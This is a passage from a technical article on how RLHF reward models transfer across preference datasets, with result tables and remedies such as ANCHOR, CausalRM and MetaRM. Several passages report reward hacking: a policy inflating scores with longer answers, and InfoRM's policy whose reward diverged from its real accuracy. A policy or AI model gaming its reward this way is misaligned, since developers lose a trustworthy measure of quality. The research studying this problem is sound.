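$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(\text{true gap} \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{\text{constant} \times \text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda}.$$

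The first term is the share of test pairs with a clear difference in quality. The complexity term shrinks as the training set grows. $\lambda$ is the connectivity between the training comparisons and the test responses. It is low if two reward models could agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test responses. In a model with weighted features, connectivity is low when some feature varies much less in the training data than in the test data. Markdown may be such a feature when the training data is HH. If style differences are twenty times smaller in training, the ratio that defines connectivity is 400 times smaller for style.

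The paper also measured connectivity and score gaps for its four explicit models, all tested on the same UltraFeedback data:

| Trained on | Accuracy | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 74.0% | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 9.0 | 11.3 |

SHP gives higher accuracy than HH and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller gaps, which fits its much higher connectivity. But HH has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and no better accuracy. UltraFeedback gives higher accuracy than SHP with lower connectivity, which the paper attributes to UltraFeedback's larger gaps. With two explanatory quantities and only four datasets, almost any result would fit.

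The experiment also departs from the theorem in two ways. The table's gaps are calculated from the trained models' scores, while the theorem uses the true scores, which would be the same for all four models. The theorem also assumes that one true reward underlies both the training and test labels, but these four datasets have different judges. The 8.2-point target shortfall from HH to UltraFeedback could therefore come from poor connectivity, different standards, or both. The bound can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it contains an unspecified constant, which leaves no number to compare with the measured accuracy.

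## Trials in training: what the lost accuracy does and what reduces it

Lower pairwise accuracy matters to a developer mainly if it makes the trained policy worse. Lin and colleagues tested this by running iterative DPO with explicit and implicit reward models. In each round, the current policy answers new prompts, a reward model labels the better and worse answers, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, while the new prompts came from Dong and colleagues' collection. The policy was Gemma-2B, and the table gives its win rate in percent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark that corrects for its judge's bias toward long answers.

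| Reward model | Before training | After DPO on UltraFeedback | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit model's labels added 3.8 points to the DPO policy's win rate and the implicit model's added 1.0, nearly all of it in the first round. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about one point. The final gap of 2.7 points is probably real, but Lin and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs.

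Poor transfer may not be the only cause. The explicit Gemma-2B model was 2.7 points more accurate than the implicit one even on UltraFeedback's own test set. The implicit scores also come from the same DPO policy that starts the first round, so the policy's errors in generating responses may carry over into the labels. The trial used only UltraFeedback, so it doesn't show how the implicit model's larger drop in accuracy from HH to Nectar would affect a policy.

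### When training becomes unstable

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic outcome. When the NVIDIA researchers ran RLHF on prompts outside the reward model's data, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they blame on misleading scores.

They trained an explicit reward model with 72 billion parameters on 82,000 pairs, more than half of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They also generated pairs in which a weaker model wrote the good answer and a stronger model wrote the bad one in response to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Such pairs should make a reward model less likely to learn which model's style usually wins, the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found on PRISM.

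To remedy the collapses, they took RLHF prompts only from the reward model's own preference data. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming prompts, where a program can check the answer. In early runs, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%.

Wang and colleagues give no figures for the collapsed runs. Their main recipe has no KL penalty, and they found that adding one helps when training collapses early. A more conventional setup might therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

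When prompts are unfamiliar in RLHF, the policy's responses to them become unfamiliar too. This may explain why the finding seems to conflict with the translation test by LeVine and colleagues, where changing only the prompts lowered an explicit model's accuracy by 2.0 points.

Training worked better with larger reward models. Wang and colleagues trained four, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, after a correction for length and formatting. With the smallest, the policy raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, a form of reward hacking, in which a policy scores higher without giving better answers.

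Some changes to training made the 7-billion-parameter reward model more usable. With a KL penalty alone, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. It came at step 550 when the researchers also averaged the loss within each response, and at step 950 when they also squeezed the rewards into the range from −1 to 1. Across these three checkpoints, ArenaHard scores rose from 46.6 to 48.7 to 50.8. With the correction for style, they rose from 43.1 to 46.6 but then fell to 45.8, so the last improvement seems to have been mostly style. The 72-billion-parameter model trained stably without these changes.

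Amazon's *Rufus-Air* describes RLHF with the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The team considered prompts from Arena, HelpSteer3 and HH. HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, at 6.7 points. But when the team trained on its prompts, reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score answers to instructions as complex as HelpSteer3's.

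Training on all of HH's prompts also harmed other skills, most visibly coding. The team removed examples with empty or otherwise degenerate responses and trained the final model on the remaining 75,815 prompts. Its win rate on the second version of Arena-Hard rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The paper gives no training result for Arena's prompts.

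HH was therefore a useful source of prompts, even though the rankings from Nikulkov's Skywork-trained model often differed from HH's labels. RLHF uses only the prompts, so a reward model can improve a policy on the crowdworkers' questions without matching their preferences.

### Does pairwise accuracy predict the result?

For the simplest use of a reward model, picking the best of several answers, a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that scores and true quality follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $\rho$. Then

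$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{average gain from best of } n = \rho\, m_n.$$

The gain is measured in standard deviations of quality. Here $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws. The accuracy formula is the earlier angle formula with $\cos\theta = \rho$.

If we assume the labels are correct, the explicit Gemma-2B model's drop in accuracy from 70.42% on HH to 68.93% on Nectar lowers $\rho$ from 0.60 to 0.56, which would reduce the gain from picking the best answer by about 6%. The implicit model's drop from 70.75% to 63.96% lowers $\rho$ from 0.61 to 0.42 and would reduce the gain by 30%. In this range, each point of accuracy lost reduces the gain by roughly 4%.

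Le and colleagues measured something close to this with explicit Llama models. Each model picked the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. "Standard" and "ANCHOR" are two of their methods for training on a weaker model's labels.

| Trained on | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Standard | 69.58 | 45.17 |
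| HelpSteer3 | ANCHOR | 72.14 | 48.86 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Standard | 70.31 | 44.18 |
| Anthropic Helpful | ANCHOR | 70.68 | 45.24 |
| UltraFeedback | Standard | 76.37 | 53.55 |
| UltraFeedback | ANCHOR | 77.44 | 55.47 |

When models are trained on the same dataset, the more accurate one also picks the best answer more often. This doesn't always hold across datasets, since the standard model trained on Anthropic Helpful has higher pairwise accuracy than the one trained on HelpSteer3 but picks the best answer less often. Still, the larger differences in accuracy correspond to the larger differences in how often models pick the best answer.

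Reinforcement learning is much less predictable, because training pushes the policy toward responses that score well, including ones unlike any in the test pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares four explicit reward models for mathematics and trains a policy with each. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods for making reward models more robust, and CausalRM is the paper's own. "Familiar" tests come from the same source as the training data, and "shifted" tests use five other sets of problems.

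| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy, familiar | Pairwise accuracy, shifted | Policy's correct answers, familiar | Policy's correct answers, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

On the shifted problems, InfoRM is only half a point less accurate than the standard reward model, but the policy trained with it is 33 points less accurate than the one trained with the standard model. GoalRM is the least accurate of the four reward models on these problems, yet its policy is the second most accurate. During the InfoRM policy's training, its predicted reward diverged sharply from its real accuracy, as happens in reward hacking.

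The four policies rank in the same order as their reward models' accuracy on the familiar test, but with only four models that could be luck. That accuracy also doesn't predict how badly InfoRM's policy does. Mathematics is a demanding case because a wrong final answer gets no credit, so the same accuracy gap might matter less in chat.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about RewardBench. Reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best policy. Their reward models came in four sizes and scored between 92.0% and 95.2%. They suspect that differences above 90% matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. Pairwise accuracy is therefore much more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing between good ones.

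### Keeping close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, starts from the idea that a pretrained language model already contains features useful for judging many kinds of text. Training on one preference dataset may replace some of them with features that help only there. ANCHOR adds a penalty for moving the network's hidden states, its internal vectors, away from those of a frozen copy:

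$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)}_{\text{match the labels}} + \lambda\big[D(x,y^a) + D(x,y^b)\big],$$

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $q$ is a small teacher model's probability that response $y^a$ is better than $y^b$, and $p$ is the larger student's. $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the student's and the frozen copy's final-layer states at token $t$ of the response, and $d$ is the dimension of each. The penalty excludes the prompt's tokens. Le and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. Training took 14% longer in a representative run, and using the finished reward model takes no extra compute.

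These results are percentages for models trained on HelpSteer3. "Original labels" refers to a student trained on the dataset's own labels instead of the teacher's.

| Starting model | Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Small teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Llama | Standard, weak labels | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Llama | ANCHOR, weak labels | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
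| Llama | Original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
| Qwen | Small teacher | 75.74 | 59.43 | 67.42 |
| Qwen | Standard, weak labels | 72.68 | 59.39 | 67.59 |
| Qwen | ANCHOR, weak labels | 76.07 | 56.82 | 72.11 |
| Qwen | Original labels | 79.23 | 58.40 | 71.88 |

With Llama, ANCHOR gains 6.7 points on Anthropic Helpful, matching the student trained on the original labels. With Qwen, it loses 2.6 points on the same dataset shift, and the student ends up below its teacher, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. Trying other penalty strengths and layers didn't fix this. The Qwen student trained on the original labels also scores slightly below the teacher, so weak labels are not the main problem for this pair of datasets.

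Averaged over all 24 moves between datasets, ANCHOR cuts the target shortfall from 6.37 to 5.45 points. The shortfall with original labels is 5.22 points, so ANCHOR removes most of the loss from weak labels but little of the loss from changing datasets.

Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR only on students trained with weak labels. The penalty might work by stopping a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. If so, it would help an ordinary reward model trained on human choices less, though it might still reduce errors learned from noisy human labels. They did not test this by adding the penalty to the students trained with original labels.

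Simpler methods achieve part of the gain. For the Llama model's move from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, stopping training early recovered 2.3 of the 6.7 points. Penalising changes in the network's weights, instead of its hidden states, recovered 4.7 points at the best of three penalty strengths. The same strength came within 0.4 points of ANCHOR on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues' main comparison uses a different strength, which does worse on Anthropic Helpful and better on UltraFeedback.

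In the best-of-four test, a standard student trained on HelpSteer3 picks the right answer 8.4 points less often than one trained on UltraFeedback, and ANCHOR recovers 3.7 of those points. For a student trained on Anthropic Helpful, the gap is 9.4 points, and ANCHOR recovers 1.1.

Hidden-state regularisation, an earlier method that Rui Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, is also meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. It keeps the layer that predicts the next word and trains the network to go on modelling text while it learns to score responses. Yang and colleagues reported better accuracy on preference data from outside the training set, but the resulting GRM reward models did about as badly as their competitors on Wu and colleagues' paraphrases.

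### Separating features and mixing datasets

CausalRM, the method with the best mathematics results, was also tested after training on HH. Yang and colleagues split the network's summary of a response into two vectors. A linear layer computes the reward from the first vector alone, and a penalty limits how much information that vector can hold. A second scoring layer is trained to predict people's choices from the second vector, while the rest of the network is trained to prevent this. Another component reconstructs the original summary from both vectors, so that neither becomes empty. Features irrelevant to quality, such as length, should then end up in the second vector.

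These are pairwise accuracies for explicit reward models trained on HH, in percent:

| Reward model | HH | MT-Bench | PKU-SafeRLHF | SHP | TruthfulQA | Average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 62.3 |

CausalRM raises average accuracy outside HH by 2.6 points, with about three quarters of the gain coming from TruthfulQA. The drop in accuracy from HH to the other datasets shrinks only from 10.9 to 10.0 points, because accuracy on HH improves as well. The difference is clearer in the policies. On prompts from the other four datasets, Qwen3-Max, used as the judge, rated the CausalRM policy's answers better in 51% of comparisons and the standard policy's better in 16%, with the rest tied.

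It is not obvious why the split should remove shortcuts. If HH's workers tended to choose longer replies, length helps to predict their choices, and the training objective rewards keeping it in the first vector. Yang and colleagues tested such a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and to 30% of each in the test data. The standard model lost 11.4 points on HH and 5.8 on the other datasets. CausalRM lost 1.7 and 1.1, so it suppresses at least this shortcut, perhaps because of the limit on information.

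Mixing datasets is the more common approach. A shortcut that works in one dataset may fail in another, so training on both should make a model rely on it less. The mixture can also cover more of the prompts and responses that the model will score. Mixing worked for Bai and colleagues on the two halves of HH and for Skywork-Reward-V2 on Arena votes, but both mixtures included data that was the same as the target kind or close to it.

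More preference data doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues also started from a 72-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 15 million varied preference pairs. It learned faster at first, but after training on the 82,000-pair mixture it scored 94.1% on RewardBench, against 95.2% for the same language model without the earlier 15 million pairs. A better test of whether mixing datasets improves transfer would hold out one dataset and keep the total number of training pairs fixed.

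### Remedies for a drifting policy

Two other remedies, both using explicit reward models, mainly address the shift in responses during RLHF as the policy moves away from its starting model.

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different answers as the policy changes. Their method, MetaRM, samples $k$ unlabelled answers to each prompt from the current policy and measures how far apart the scores are:

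$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_j)|\big).$$

Each training step first makes a trial change to the reward model's parameters $\theta$ that increases $J$. It then computes the ordinary preference loss at the trial parameters and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters. This favours changes that both fit the old labels and spread out the scores of the new answers.

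On HH's helpfulness prompts, the policy's win rate against its starting model was 39% after one round of MetaRM and RLHF, 73% after three and 67% after four. GPT-4 judged 100 prompts for each figure, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The starting model had no RLHF, so these win rates include the ordinary benefit of RLHF. MetaRM also has no way to check that it spreads the scores in the right order, so if a reward model scores the worse of two new answers higher, MetaRM could widen the gap.

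Dou and colleagues also tested a change of dataset, using OpenAssistant conversations and PKU-SafeRLHF. They adapted the reward model with unlabelled answers to the new prompts and report that this produced better policies than other methods did. However, they judged the policies by win rate, which doesn't measure how much pairwise accuracy the method recovers.

The other remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the cases a model will meet. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrain the reward model on its original pairs, with each pair weighted by how likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to write both responses, relative to the starting policy $\pi_1$:

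$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}.$$

This needs no new labels. The raw weights can be very large, so the researchers flatten them, partly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of $e^{25}$ into about 1.03. After each retraining, they also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

A 1-billion-parameter policy trained to summarise Reddit posts had a win rate against reference summaries of 62.9% with ordinary PPO, 71.4% with one correction and 73.6% with two. A larger reward model scored the summaries in place of human judges. On a chatbot task, win rates rose less, from 66.1% to 69.5% for one policy and from 21.3% to at most 25.3% for another.

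Ackermann and colleagues designed the correction for a drifting policy, and it would not carry over easily from HH to Arena. The formula needs the probability of each response under both the models that wrote the old responses and those that wrote the new ones. These probabilities are hard to get for Arena because its responses come from many chatbots, some of them proprietary. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates similar weights with classifiers, but uses them to train the policy instead of the reward model. The formula also assumes that the prompts and the judge stay the same, so both cancel out of the weight, and even perfect weights would not correct for a change in how responses are labelled.

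### Detecting a shift without labels

If a reward model can't be made reliable on new data, a warning would still help. LeVine and colleagues adapted a measure from image classification, the energy score, which needs only the two scores in a pair:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\right).$$

A higher energy score is supposed to mean less familiar text. The test used the translated summaries. AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a translated pair gets a higher energy score than an ordinary one. The last column gives the share of ordinary pairs flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of the translated ones.

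| Translated | AUROC | Ordinary pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Even in the best case, if 100 of 1,000 pairs were translated, catching 95 of them would mean also flagging about 540 of the 900 ordinary pairs. Most language-identification software would do far better on these pairs, so the result is not encouraging for shifts that are harder to detect.

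The energy score also has a basic problem, because a reward model's scores are only relative. Adding 10 to both scores in a pair leaves the training loss unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. Low energy may also just mean the answers are good. The average Skywork scores in *Rufus-Air* give energies of about −17 for Arena, −10 for HelpSteer3 and +4 for HH. HH is the least familiar dataset by this measure, yet its prompts worked for training and HelpSteer3's did not.

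### What 500 labelled pairs can show

The most direct check before reusing a reward model is to label a small sample of the target data. The prompts should come from the intended use, and the responses from the policy that the reward model will train. Using one pair per prompt keeps the pairs independent. The labels should come from whoever the developer wants the reward model to agree with.

Suppose the reward model ranks 340 of 500 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 68%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

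$$0.68 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{500}} = 0.68 \pm 0.041,$$

or about 64% to 72%. If the model's accuracy on a large source test was 70%, the sample is consistent with a loss of six points or a gain of two. It couldn't confirm a loss as small as the explicit Gemma-2B model's 1.5 points from HH to Nectar. It would probably detect the implicit model's 6.8-point loss, since 64% on 500 pairs gives an interval of roughly 60% to 68%. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 2,100 pairs, and one point takes about 8,400.

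Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than testing each on a separate sample, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, only model A is right on 60 and only model B is right on 35. A leads by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 8.8. With separate samples of 500, the margin of error would be close to 6 points, too wide to show which model is better.

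If one of the two models was trained on target data, the same comparison estimates the target shortfall. Otherwise, a second set of labels can at least show how much of the error is label noise. If two independent judges agree on 80% of pairs and make random errors at the same rate, about 11% of the labels are wrong. A measured accuracy of 68% would then mean a true accuracy of about 73%, and a perfect model would score only 89%.

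Some of the sample should cover known points of conflict, such as refusals or pairs in which the worse answer is longer. With a hundred such pairs, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, which is wide but small enough to detect the reversal of a preference as strong as Arena voters' dislike of refusals.

The sample also goes out of date once training starts. InfoRM's accuracy on fixed pairs looked normal while its policy was failing. Developers should therefore periodically label some new pairs from the current policy and check whether the reward model still scores the answers people prefer higher than the others.
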